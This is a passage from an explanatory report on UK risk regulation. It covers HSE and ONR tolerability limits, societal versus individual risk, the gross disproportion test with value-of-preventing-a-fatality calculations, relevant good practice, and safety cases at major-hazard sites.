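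Inspectors should not press for improvements once a plant's estimated risks are below the lower level and the estimates are credible, which makes that level useful to companies. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new reactor design cites HSE guidance that meeting the Basic Safety Objectives can be important support for the argument that risks are ALARP.

### Canvey Island

A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people would die together. HSE took its limit for large accidents from a study of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where industrial installations endangered people living nearby. HSE published reports on the danger in 1978 and 1981. The study led to safety improvements, which HSE calculated had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the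 remaining risk was just tolerable.

In 1992 HSE compared this figure with other disasters. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to ensure that the yearly chance of a tide overwhelming it was below 1 in 1,000. The estimated chance of an air crash killing 500 people in Britain was also about 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred from these "rough comparisons" that 1 in 1,000 a year was the most society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that society preferred less than 1 in 5,000. Where society had some choice about accepting the hazard, as with nuclear power, it could reasonably demand an even lower chance.

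HSE then looked for a similarly serious nuclear accident and settled on one that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely to cause such an accident as the Canvey installations were to cause theirs.

This is weak evidence for a national limit. Ministers were judging one existing site after the improvements, and closing it would have been costly. HSE also described the Canvey estimate as conservative, meaning that it probably overstated the danger. If so, the risk that ministers tolerated was smaller than the limit HSE based on the estimate.

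Official readings of the Canvey decision also differ. In a 1991 study of the transport of dangerous substances, an advisory committee of the Health and Safety Commission took the decision to mean that a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident killing 500 people was just tolerable. Ten years later, in R2P2, HSE relied on the same decision but changed 500 deaths to 50. It treated the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE did not explain the change where it set the figure.

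The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical plant one company runs at one site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warned that it might not suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium, let alone a worldwide catastrophe.

### Frequency-number curves

One point is not enough to judge a site that could have many kinds of accident. Engineers plot a frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, which shows how often accidents might kill at least a given number of people. To draw it, they list the possible accidents from most to least deadly and add up the frequencies as they go down the list.

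Suppose a site could have three different accidents. The last column below gives the limit for each number of deaths, taken from a line drawn through HSE's 50-death point.

| Deaths | Yearly chance of this accident | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 820 | 1 in 500 |

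The site passes at every point on the line. HSE drew the line in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn. COMAH is the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which govern sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. The line has a slope of -1 on a logarithmic graph, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. HSE set the broadly acceptable line a hundred times lower, at 1 in 500,000 a year for 50 deaths.

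A slope of -1 adds no special penalty for large accidents. A steeper line would add one, which many people would want because a disaster that kills 100 people shocks the country in a way that 100 separate deaths do not. HSE moved away from such weighting. Its COMAH guidance noted that research had questioned the practice, and HSE preferred to judge sites by their potential loss of life, the average number of deaths expected in a year.

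Both methods treat all deaths as equal. HSE acknowledged that people may care more about the death of a child, a death from cancer or irreversible harm to future generations, but said there were no agreed weights for these.

ONR is stricter than HSE about large accidents. Its 2026 draft, like the rest of its framework, sets two levels. For accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, the Basic Safety Level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower level is 1 in 10 million. HSE's line would allow such accidents ten times as often as the Basic Safety Level does. ONR also counts more deaths, because it includes cancers that develop years later and far from the site. In 1992, HSE had argued for caution about nuclear accidents because Britain had many reactors, any of which could fail, and because a very large accident could make land and buildings unusable.

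### When every individual passes and the site fails

The difference between individual and societal risk matters when HSE advises councils on building near hazardous plants. HSE advises against most housing where a hypothetical resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, and does not object where it would be below 1 in a million. These limits are much stricter than the general limit for the public, because refusing permission for a house costs far less than protecting one that already exists.

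A supermarket does not fit this test well. In a 1992 example, HSE imagined one where a resident's risk would be 1 in 100,000. Each shopper runs a very small risk because they are there only briefly, but the building is full of people and an accident would be a disaster. HSE therefore treats a shop with 100 people at its busiest as equivalent to ten houses.

The same thing can happen around an existing plant. Suppose 3,000 people live in an even ring around a chemical works. The only serious danger is a release of toxic gas, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. The wind is equally likely to carry the gas in any direction, and the gas would kill the 60 people in its path. The workers would survive because they have a gas-tight control room.

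Each resident has a 60 in 3,000, or 1 in 50, chance of being in the path of the gas. That resident's yearly risk is therefore 1/2,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the limit for the public. But the works still fails the societal test, because the yearly chance of an accident that kills more than 50 people is 1 in 2,000, two and a half times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000.

Now suppose a developer builds enough houses in the gaps to double the population, while nothing changes at the works. A release would kill 120 of the 6,000 people, so each resident's risk is still 1 in 100,000. But HSE's line sets a limit of about 1 in 12,000 a year for 120 deaths, and the chance of a release is six times that limit.

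### How companies misuse the figures

Engineers at major-hazard sites often confuse the two kinds of risk, according to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a conference paper by four safety consultants (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018). The paper focuses on layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding whether a plant needs another safeguard. An engineer estimates how often one possible accident would happen with the existing safeguards and compares the result with a target. If the estimate is far above the target, the company may have to install an expensive automatic shutdown system.

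The consultants had seen engineers reason that if the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. The engineers had confused individual limits, which stay the same however many people are exposed, with societal limits, which become stricter as the number of deaths rises.

Another mistake is to compare the risk of a single accident with a limit meant to cover many. If ten possible accidents each carry a risk just under a worker's limit, the total is almost ten times the limit. Stanley and colleagues go further and count every hazard a person meets, at home as well as at work. HSE did not require that. In 1992 it set the public limit for the risk from any single large plant, so an assessor has to add up the risks of accidents at that plant but can leave out other hazards, such as electric wiring in nearby homes.

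An engineer who uses a correct method can still be misled by looking at the wrong workers. In one of the paper's examples, an accident kills six of a plant's 30 operators, who work different shifts, and four of its eight maintenance technicians. If the accident happens, a technician has a 1 in 2 chance of being killed, compared with 1 in 5 for an operator, even though more operators die.

Stanley and colleagues found that similar plants sometimes used targets that differed by a factor of ten or more for no clear reason. A target that is too lenient leaves workers without a safeguard they need, while one that is too strict wastes money. In some assessments, several errors happened to cancel out.

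The consultants do not object to targets as such, and they derive their own from R2P2. For a single accident that kills one person, they suggest a maximum frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year at an existing site and 1 in 100,000 at a new one. These figures allow for about ten similar accidents at each site, an assumption they admit will often be wrong. They mainly demand that companies explain where a target came from.

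Although HSE warned companies not to treat R2P2 as a manual, it lets them copy the approach if they allow for the difference between their position and the regulator's. However, Stanley and colleagues report that major-hazard sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's, so in practice the guideline works much like a minimum standard.

HSE has been more lenient about societal risk. According to its COMAH guidance, HSE did not enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". The chemical works with 3,000 neighbours would have been such a case. HSE would have encouraged its operator to make cheap improvements voluntarily and to consider larger ones when the plant was due for replacement.

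This policy is hard to reconcile with the Act. Stanley and colleagues cite a 2009 report by HSE and its laboratory, which concluded that an operator who ignores societal risk may not have shown compliance with the law if an accident could harm more than one person. The widow's lawyers in *Edwards* made much the same point when they asked the court to count every miner the supports would protect. An inspector who agreed that societal risk counts would not need the 50-death limit to challenge the chemical works. A release that kills 60 people once in 2,000 years causes an average of 0.03 deaths a year, and the operator would have to weigh the cost of each further precaution against how much it would reduce that average.

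## How the gross disproportion test is calculated

To weigh an average of 0.03 deaths a year against the cost of a precaution, the operator of that chemical works needs to know the monetary value of preventing a death and the ratio of cost to benefit above which the disproportion counts as gross. The government publishes the value, but HSE has always refused to fix the ratio.

### The formula

A company may refuse a safety measure only if:

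cost > disproportion factor × benefit

where:

benefit = fall in accident frequency × harm per accident in money × years of operation

The cost is what the company itself would spend or lose by adopting the measure. The fall in accident frequency is the yearly chance of the accident without the measure, minus the yearly chance with it. If a new valve would cut the chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 50,000, the fall is 0.0001 − 0.00002, or 0.00008 a year. To find the harm per accident, the company estimates how many people the accident would kill and how many it would injure, then multiplies each number by a standard money value. The years of operation are the number of years the measure would keep preventing accidents, often the remaining life of the plant.

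The disproportion factor weights the test towards safety. If the factor were 1, the formula would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and a company could refuse any measure whose cost exceeded its benefit. A factor of 10 requires the company to adopt even a measure that costs nine times its benefit.

Most companies never do the gross disproportion calculation. HSE expects established good practice to settle the straightforward cases, and says a simple comparison of costs and benefits is often enough for the rest. The full calculation is mainly for major hazards and unusual situations where no good practice exists.

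### The value of preventing a fatality

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is the amount the government assigns to a risk reduction expected to prevent one death. It does not put a price on any particular person's life. Economists derive it from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £25 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay £2.5 million, so the VPF would be £2.5 million.

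That is roughly the value British companies use now. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, which it took from the transport department's method for appraising new roads. UKOPA, the association of companies that run Britain's onshore pipelines, raised that figure in line with retail prices to about £2.5 million for 2025. Its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends this as a minimum.

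The transport department still updates its own value. *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), from the rail regulator ORR, reproduces the November 2014 value of £1,640,134 in 2010 prices. About £1.08 million of this was for human costs, £564,000 for lost output and only £968 for medical and ambulance costs. ORR also raises the value by about 2% a year on top of inflation, because people put a higher value on safety as their incomes grow. UKOPA's figure allows only for inflation, which is a good reason to treat it as a minimum.

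On the main railway network, a major injury counts as a tenth of a death and a reportable minor injury as one two-hundredth. HSE publishes figures for what an injury costs the employer alone, but warns in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* that these are not normally suitable on their own for a social cost-benefit analysis. Most of the harm falls on the injured person, so an employer who counted only its own losses would understate the benefit of preventing the injury.

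If preventing a death is valued at £2.5 million, the chemical works' 0.03 deaths a year come to £75,000 a year. If the works has 20 years left to run, eliminating the danger would be worth £1.5 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the operator might have to spend up to £15 million to do so.

### HSE's chemical plant

HSE gives the example of a company deciding how much it could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant. The explosion would kill 20 people and cause 40 major and 200 minor injuries. The chance of it happening is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

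The figures below come from a July 2004 draft of HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist*, which marked the money values as provisional.

| Harm | Number of people | Value for each | Harm per explosion | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £25,000,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £5,600,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £2,200,000 | £550 |
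| Total | | | £32,800,000 | £8,200 |

HSE multiplied each figure in the fourth column by the yearly chance of an explosion, then by the plant's 25-year life, to get the fifth column. For the deaths, £25 million × 1/100,000 is £250 a year, or £6,250 over 25 years.

HSE then chose a disproportion factor. It thought a factor above 10 was unlikely, even for an explosion this severe, so it concluded that spending up to about £82,000 might be reasonably practicable. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

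This sum is small for an explosion that would kill 20 people because the chance of it happening at any time in the plant's 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000. The VPF has doubled since the draft, and if the injury values have doubled too, the ceiling today would be about £164,000.

The calculation also assumes that the measure works perfectly. A measure that halved the chance of an explosion would justify only half the spending. HSE therefore offers the method as a coarse screen, which a company can use to rule out a very expensive measure before spending money on working out exactly how effective it would be.

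### Where disproportion factors come from

The courts never put a number on gross disproportion, and the usual figures come from the Sizewell B inquiry. According to ONR's October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, former HSE head John Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was higher.

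HSE calls such figures rules of thumb and says inspectors must judge each case separately. Its one firm principle is that the factor should rise with the risk. An operator whose neighbours are close to the intolerable limit has to pay more for the same reduction in risk than one whose neighbours face little risk.

HSE came nearest to setting a scale for the disproportion factor in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites that it has since withdrawn. The factor was at least 10 at the top of the tolerable band and at least 1, possibly at least 2, at the bottom. Inspectors had to use professional judgement in between. The formula did not apply above the tolerable band.

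The bottom of this scale is hard to reconcile with the law. If the factor is 1, a company can refuse a measure that costs slightly more than its benefit, which is not a gross disproportion. The same guidance required the disproportion always to be gross. HSE suggested 2 partly to allow for error, since risk estimates are too rough to distinguish a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 1.

HSE's own example does not fit the scale well either. Under HSE's line for major-hazard sites, the risk of an accident that kills 20 people becomes broadly acceptable at about 1 in 200,000 a year, and the explosion is only twice as likely. A factor of 1 or 2 would put the ceiling on spending between £8,200 and £16,400. HSE used 10 because so many people would die, so the choice of factor depends heavily on whether the assessor looks at the likelihood of an accident or its severity.

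Martin Goose, who led a group of HSE specialists assessing major-hazard sites, tried to combine the two in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step* (2006). He proposed scoring a site on the average number of deaths per accident, the expected deaths per year, and how much worse the worst accident would be than the average one. He took a logarithm of each, so that a tenfold increase adds one to the score, and set a minimum score of 1. He then multiplied the three scores and added 3.

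One of his examples was a site with two 80-tonne chlorine tanks. An average accident there would kill 2.5 people, which gives a score of 1. The expected number of deaths was 0.0066 a year, for a score of 2.8. The worst accident would kill 4,515 people, about 1,800 times the average, for a score of 3.3. The factor is 1 × 2.8 × 3.3 + 3, or about 12. A depot for liquefied petroleum gas had a factor of just under 10.

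Goose did not claim that the method was scientifically true, and he had adjusted it downwards so that fewer results would exceed the customary 10. The method also gives different results for a whole site and for its parts. The chlorine site scores 12 as a whole, but some of its pipework scores only about 5. An operator who assessed one pipe at a time could therefore reject measures that an assessment of the whole site would require.

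Industry mostly uses round numbers for the disproportion factor. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to any pipeline company that has not set its own. It reports that the Irish regulator requires a factor of at least 2, and a robust justification for anything below 10. According to slides from a UKOPA meeting (2006), the factor is "rarely" above about 30.

*The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a report ONR commissioned from economists, recommended refining the guidance on gross disproportion. ONR accepted the recommendation, but its 2025 guide still repeats Locke's figures and says that the law offers no definitive answer.

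### How the factor changes the verdict

UKOPA's guide gives two invented examples of pipelines, each with two possible safety measures. In one example, the pipeline runs through a suburb, and the operator could lay 100 metres of protective slabs over it for £125,000, or £3,125 a year over 40 years. The slabs would cut the expected casualties by 0.000364 a year. Dividing the yearly cost by that reduction gives about £8.6 million for each casualty prevented, or 3.4 times the VPF.

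UKOPA did the same sum for the other three measures. The table shows what the operator would have to do at three disproportion factors.

| Measure | Cost as a multiple of benefit | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs, suburban pipeline | 3.4 | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| Extra patrols, suburban pipeline | 4.1 | May refuse | Must adopt | Must adopt |
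| Slabs, rural pipeline | 10.1 | May refuse | May refuse, narrowly | Must adopt |
| Thicker pipe, rural pipeline | 24.9 | May refuse | May refuse | Must adopt |

Both operators could refuse every measure if the factor were 3, which Locke thought was the most that workers' risks could justify, but they would have to adopt them all if it were 30. UKOPA uses 10, so it concludes that the suburban pipeline is not yet ALARP and that the rural slabs are borderline. It tells the rural operator to check every assumption before refusing the slabs. A VPF of £2.54 million instead of £2.5 million would reverse the rural result.

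The order in which an operator considers the measures can matter as much as the factor. Once the suburban operator has laid the slabs, little risk remains. Patrols would then cost 14 times their benefit even if they removed all of it, and the operator could refuse them. But HSE told its major-hazard inspectors to compare every option, or combination of options, with the same starting point. On that basis, slabs and patrols together cost between five and six times their benefit, and the operator would have to adopt both.

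An economist would object that HSE's method hides the poor value of the second measure behind the good value of the first. The arithmetic behind this objection is correct, but HSE's method stops a company from choosing a cheap partial measure first and then using it to justify refusing further measures.

### Which costs count

A company may count what it would spend to buy, install, run and maintain the measure and to train staff to use it. It may not count extravagant versions of the equipment, which HSE calls "gold plating", or costs that fall on other people. On the railway, ORR does not let a train company count the inconvenience to passengers when it closes a line to fit safety equipment, but the company can count any compensation it pays them and the interest on money it borrows for the work.

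Lost production needs more care because it can exceed the price of the equipment. A company may count the income it loses if it shuts down a plant solely to install the measure. If the plant was going to close for maintenance anyway, the company may count only the income lost on the extra days of closure. When lost production is the main reason for refusing a measure, HSE expects the company to show that the cost would still be grossly disproportionate if the work were done during a planned shutdown.

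Some production is only delayed. If an oil platform stops for a month, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. HSE lets the company count any additional operating costs and interest on the delayed income, but not the value of the oil. But if the company recovers the month's output only when the field closes in 20 years, interest at 3.5% comes to about half of the output's value.

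A safety measure may also save the company money, for instance by preventing damage to its own plant. HSE subtracts such savings from the cost rather than adding them to the benefit. This matters because only the benefit is multiplied by the disproportion factor. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, prevents £8,000 of harm to people and saves £20,000 of damage to the plant. Under HSE's method, the net cost is £80,000, ten times the benefit. If the company counted the savings as a benefit, the £100,000 cost would be only 3.6 times the £28,000 benefit.

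The benefits of a safety measure include preventing injuries and ill health as well as deaths, and avoiding the cost of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004), from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, criticised HSE's example for leaving out clean-up costs, which other HSE guidance included. It added that lost business and damage to a company's reputation can outweigh everything else in the calculation. HSE does not require companies to count those losses but acknowledges that they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology.

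### Costs and benefits in future years

A company usually pays for a safety measure at once and gets the benefit over many years. Economists discount future sums by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, because people prefer to receive money sooner and pay it later. HSE discounts costs at the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year but safety benefits at only 1.5%, because it expects the value people put on safety to grow by about 2% a year as they become richer. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis*, on proposed changes to accident reporting, applies the same two rates.

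At these rates, £1,000 of costs in 25 years' time counts as £423 today, while £1,000 of safety benefits counts as £689. A measure whose costs come late therefore looks better after discounting. HSE tells companies to check whether discounting would change the result before they reject such a measure.

Discounting has the opposite effect on a measure that the company pays for immediately. HSE's chemical plant example leaves discounting out. Including it would reduce the benefit from £8,200 to about £6,800 and the ceiling from £82,000 to £68,000. UKOPA's guide mentions discounting, but its examples also leave it out and just spread the cost evenly over 40 years. If the rural operator paid for the slabs at the start and discounted the benefits at 1.5%, the slabs would cost almost 14 times their benefit instead of 10.1 times, and the case would no longer be borderline.

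Over very long periods, discounting can make almost any future harm look small. HSE treats calculations that run beyond 50 years with caution. ONR expects operators to protect future generations as well as the present one. It typically rejects the argument that an operator should delay dismantling an old nuclear plant because the discounted cost of doing the work later is lower.

### Why the calculation cannot decide a case alone

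HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis alone does not show that a risk is ALARP. The main reason is that the inputs are so uncertain. HSE warned its major-hazard inspectors that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance of the explosion at the chemical plant were 1 in 10,000 a year, the ceiling on spending would be £820,000. The company would then have to install a £200,000 safeguard that it could refuse under the lower estimate. For a technology with no record of major accidents, such as frontier AI, the range of estimates would be far wider.

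HSE therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the company varies its assumptions one at a time to see whether the answer changes. If an important input could be wrong by a factor of three, the cost must be at least three times the limit to persuade HSE, unless the company has already used the most cautious value. In the chemical plant example, the company would need a cost of about £246,000, not £82,000, to make a convincing case for refusal.

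HSE also does not let a company use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk, poor engineering or a breach of another legal duty. The company can reject relevant good practice, such as the workshop's machine guard, on grounds of cost only if its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

Because of these restrictions, the formula is mostly used to decide whether a company must go beyond normal good practice. Even then, ONR treats the test as mainly a reasoned argument about what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. The calculation supports that argument, and it is most useful when no plausible change in the assumptions would reverse the result.

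### Objections to the factor and to the VPF

Economists normally recommend spending on safety until the last pound buys a pound's worth of benefit. The gross disproportion test requires companies to spend beyond that point. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve this apparent conflict with conventional cost-benefit analysis.

With a disproportion factor of 10 and a VPF of £2.5 million, a company may have to spend up to £25 million to prevent one expected death. If a road scheme could prevent deaths for £2.5 million each, the same £25 million would prevent ten. The government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends consistent values for this reason, so that departments do more where safety is cheap and less where the benefits do not justify the cost.

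This argument is strongest for public money, since a government can move funds from one safety programme to another. A pipeline company that saves £25 million by refusing a safeguard will not spend it on road safety. The company also keeps the savings while its neighbours bear the risk, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A factor above 1 gives some weight to that unfairness, although this reasoning does not justify 10 specifically.

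Another objection is that the factor counts people's dislike of risk twice. The VPF is based on what people would pay to be safer, so it already includes that dislike. Goose warned against counting the tilt towards safety twice, especially when valuing harm to people. The factor repeats what the VPF measures if it is there because people dread death, but it adds something new if it allows for errors in the estimates or for the special harm of a disaster.

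But a company that uses the factor as an allowance for error should not also exaggerate every estimate. Overstating the accident frequency threefold and then applying a factor of 10 has the same effect as applying a factor of 30 to the accurate frequency. To avoid this, HSE applied its scale only to "cautious best estimates" of the risk and to realistic costs.

The evidence for the VPF itself is open to question. The figure comes from work on road safety, where people face small, familiar risks and have some control over them. They may feel differently about a toxic cloud from a factory they never chose to live near. In its draft checklist, HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer, which implies that one figure does not suit every kind of death. The government's appraisal guidance supports further studies of how the value should vary with circumstances.

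A published VPF lets an inspector see and challenge the value a company uses for preventing a death. Some people object to any such figure on moral grounds, because it lets a company calculate that preventing a death would cost too much. But a company that refuses a precaution without doing the calculation makes the same decision without disclosing the value it used. Scrutiny is still limited, because the company estimates the frequencies, draws up the list of measures and proposes the disproportion factor, and neighbours who never see the calculation cannot dispute it.

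The factor may soon change. According to Nail, whose law firm had suggested a nearly identical test, the nuclear taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate after a "multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk". The government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, as 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) reports. In a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), the government promised interim guidance immediately and aimed to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to the time Parliament needs for legislation. The proposed wording would probably lower the factors that companies use, but it doesn't specify a number either.

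## How a company shows that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable

Most companies can skip the gross disproportion calculation, because other companies have usually faced the same hazard, and regulators and industry have agreed on how to control it. HSE decides the great majority of cases by checking whether a company has adopted those measures. HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

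### Relevant good practice

HSE calls these agreed measures relevant good practice. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines good practice as the standards HSE has judged to satisfy the law when a company applies them properly to the right kind of case. "Best practice" usually means something stricter than the legal minimum.

Approved codes of practice have the most legal force. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the points the code covers. HSE also recognises its own guidance as good practice, and it may recognise technical standards, guidance from other government departments, or guidance that a trade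 association has agreed for its industry. Even an unwritten practice can count if an industry has clearly settled on it.

A practice does not qualify just because it is common. HSE checks that whoever developed it weighed the risks against the costs and considered what was technically feasible. The practice should rely as far as possible on removing hazards and on physical engineering rather than on written procedures and protective clothing. It must also be clear which situations it covers.

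A company can follow good practice instead of doing a calculation, because the people who set the practice have already compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The company still has to show that the practice is up to date and fits its own circumstances. It may control the risk in another way, but HSE will want assurance that the risk is no higher than it would be under good practice.

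The standard changes as technology improves, prices fall, people learn more about a hazard or the public becomes less willing to accept it. A new plant must meet current good practice from the start. The owner of an older plant must compare it with the new standard and make whatever upgrades are reasonably practicable. If a revised code calls for automatic valves that stop storage tanks from overflowing, but fitting them to an old site would cost far too much, the owner should still look for a partial solution, such as an independent alarm.

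This system depends on someone keeping the standards up to date. The knitting companies in *Baker* escaped liability because they had followed an official noise code, although some of their workers had lost hearing at noise levels the code allowed.

### ONR's 2026 policy on good practice

If inspectors treat good practice as compulsory, a goal-setting law starts to work like a prescriptive one. In *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), ONR announced a new policy team to correct misunderstandings about relevant good practice, partly through workshops for inspectors and industry. In September 2026 it published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*.

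In its summary of the policy, reprinted with Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), ONR emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors can draw on approved codes, published guidance, international sources and industries other than nuclear power. ONR says the policy will make regulation more efficient without lowering standards.

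ONR is right about the law, because the 1974 Act requires only what is reasonably practicable. But that may not help companies much if inspectors continue to treat current good practice as the minimum, as HSE does. The wider choice of sources could help them more. For example, a reactor operator might be able to cite a control that chemical plants already use instead of developing a nuclear version.

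The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drawn up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, also encourages companies to rely on good practice. Where a definitive practice exists and fits the case, following it may be enough, without new studies. The government wanted companies and regulators to agree sooner on when "enough evidence is enough", because companies had reported that uncertainty about this led to extra work and overcautious decisions.

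### The demonstration at a chemical site

The COMAH Regulations require the operator of a site that holds large amounts of dangerous substances to do everything necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm if one happens, and to show the regulator that it has done so. HSE treats this as the ALARP duty. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018), a paper by two safety consultants, says that the shortest possible demonstration consists of just two claims: that good practice covers everything the company does, and that the company follows it.

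Few major-hazard sites can stop there. HSE warned its inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Suppose a company stores toxic liquid chlorine in large tanks near a town. HSE's withdrawn COMAH guidance described one way such a company could show that its risk was as low as reasonably practicable, but let companies choose another.

The company starts by listing its dangerous substances, how much of each it holds, and who lives and works nearby. It also checks whether an accident at a neighbouring plant could set off one of its own. Next it identifies every possible major accident and chooses a representative set to study in detail. For each of these, it estimates how likely the accident is, how far any gas would spread, and how many people it would kill or injure.

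The company then compares the results with the tolerability bands. It must act immediately on any intolerable risk. For risks in the tolerable band, it starts with the most frequent of the worst accidents and answers the questions "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" It then does the same for less serious accidents.

The company lists the further measures it could take. It should first consider removing the hazard, and only then ways of protecting people from it. The table applies a common version of this order of preference to the chlorine site.

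| Type of measure | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent safety | Remove or shrink the hazard | Replace chlorine with a less dangerous chemical |
| Prevention | Stop an accident from starting | Protect the tanks and pipes from vehicles |
| Control | Stop a small accident from growing | Fit valves that close when a detector senses gas |
| Mitigation | Reduce the harm | Install alarms and give workers a gas-tight shelter |

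Measures near the top of the order are generally more reliable because they depend less on good management. Removing a tank eliminates the chance that it will leak, whereas an automatic valve gives no protection if someone forgets to switch it back on after a test. Rushton and Finch treat the order as a way to get the most effective ideas considered early, and warn against applying it rigidly. A company should not reject a useful alarm because it fears that installing one would look like admitting it should have replaced the chlorine.

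Some measures move a risk from one group to another. If the company kept its chlorine in small drums instead of large tanks, the neighbours would be safer, but the workers who change the drums would be in more danger. HSE subtracts the added danger to the workers from the benefit to the neighbours.

Once good practice is in place, the company must adopt every other measure that makes sense on engineering grounds, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. It may need the full calculation at this stage. It cannot choose a much cheaper option that gives less protection if the safer one is also reasonably practicable.

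The demonstration depends on how complete the list of measures is. HSE told its inspectors that if neither they nor the operator can identify any further measure that looks reasonable, the risk is ALARP. A company that missed a reasonable measure could therefore pass if its inspector missed it too. HSE commissioned a database of possible measures to help inspectors find such gaps.

### How much analysis is enough

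HSE expects more analysis as the risk approaches the intolerable level. If the risk is broadly acceptable, the company may only need to show that it follows current codes and standards. Higher in the tolerable band, it has to search harder for further measures. Near the top, it may need a full quantified risk assessment, which gives numerical estimates of the frequency and consequences of accidents.

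Deciding how carefully to assess a risk is slightly circular, because a company needs some idea of the risk first. Operators were also reluctant to pay for full assessments, which take a long time and require specialist skills. HSE gave its assessors a quick method that combined the largest number of people an accident could kill with how often that accident might happen. The result was rough, but assessors could use it to challenge a company that had done too little analysis.

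When an accident could have very serious consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that failure is improbable, so more analysis does not always mean more numbers. A company cannot make up for poor pipework with a detailed estimate of how rarely the pipes will burst.

### The safety case

At the most hazardous sites, the company uses a safety case to show that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Under the COMAH Regulations, the document is called a safety report. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for AI.

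Disasters led governments to require safety cases. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, killed 28 workers. Two years later an accident at Seveso, in Italy, contaminated a wide area with dioxin. Rushton and Finch note that both accidents surprised the public, and that neither plant had received more scrutiny than less dangerous sites. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Barrell, then head of HSE's offshore division, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to make governments and industry notice weaknesses in the rules.

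The company writes the safety case because it knows the plant and has the legal duty. Its managers need the document as much as the regulator does. Rushton and Finch found a safety report that had gone only to the company's safety manager and the control room, and asked how the company's leaders had come to know and support its contents. A safety case can also give false reassurance, as one did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

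The inspector tests the company's argument but does not redesign the plant. Rushton and Finch compare a poor safety report to a pile of bricks in a river where there should be a bridge. The company has supplied plenty of data sheets and diagrams but has not explained how they show that the plant is safe.

In one example, a regulator thought that a company prevented explosions in a reactor by keeping the fuel concentration too high for the mixture to burn. The regulator asked why the company did not treat the fuel monitor as safety equipment. The company explained that it relied instead on keeping the oxygen level too low for combustion, and that it did treat the oxygen monitor as safety equipment. A clear statement of how the plant stayed safe would have avoided the confusion.

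Regulators can back up their questions by refusing permission. A nuclear operator needs ONR's agreement for its site licence and again at certain later stages of a project, called hold points. An offshore platform may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case. Under the 1974 Act, inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice, without first going to court, to stop work that risks serious injury.

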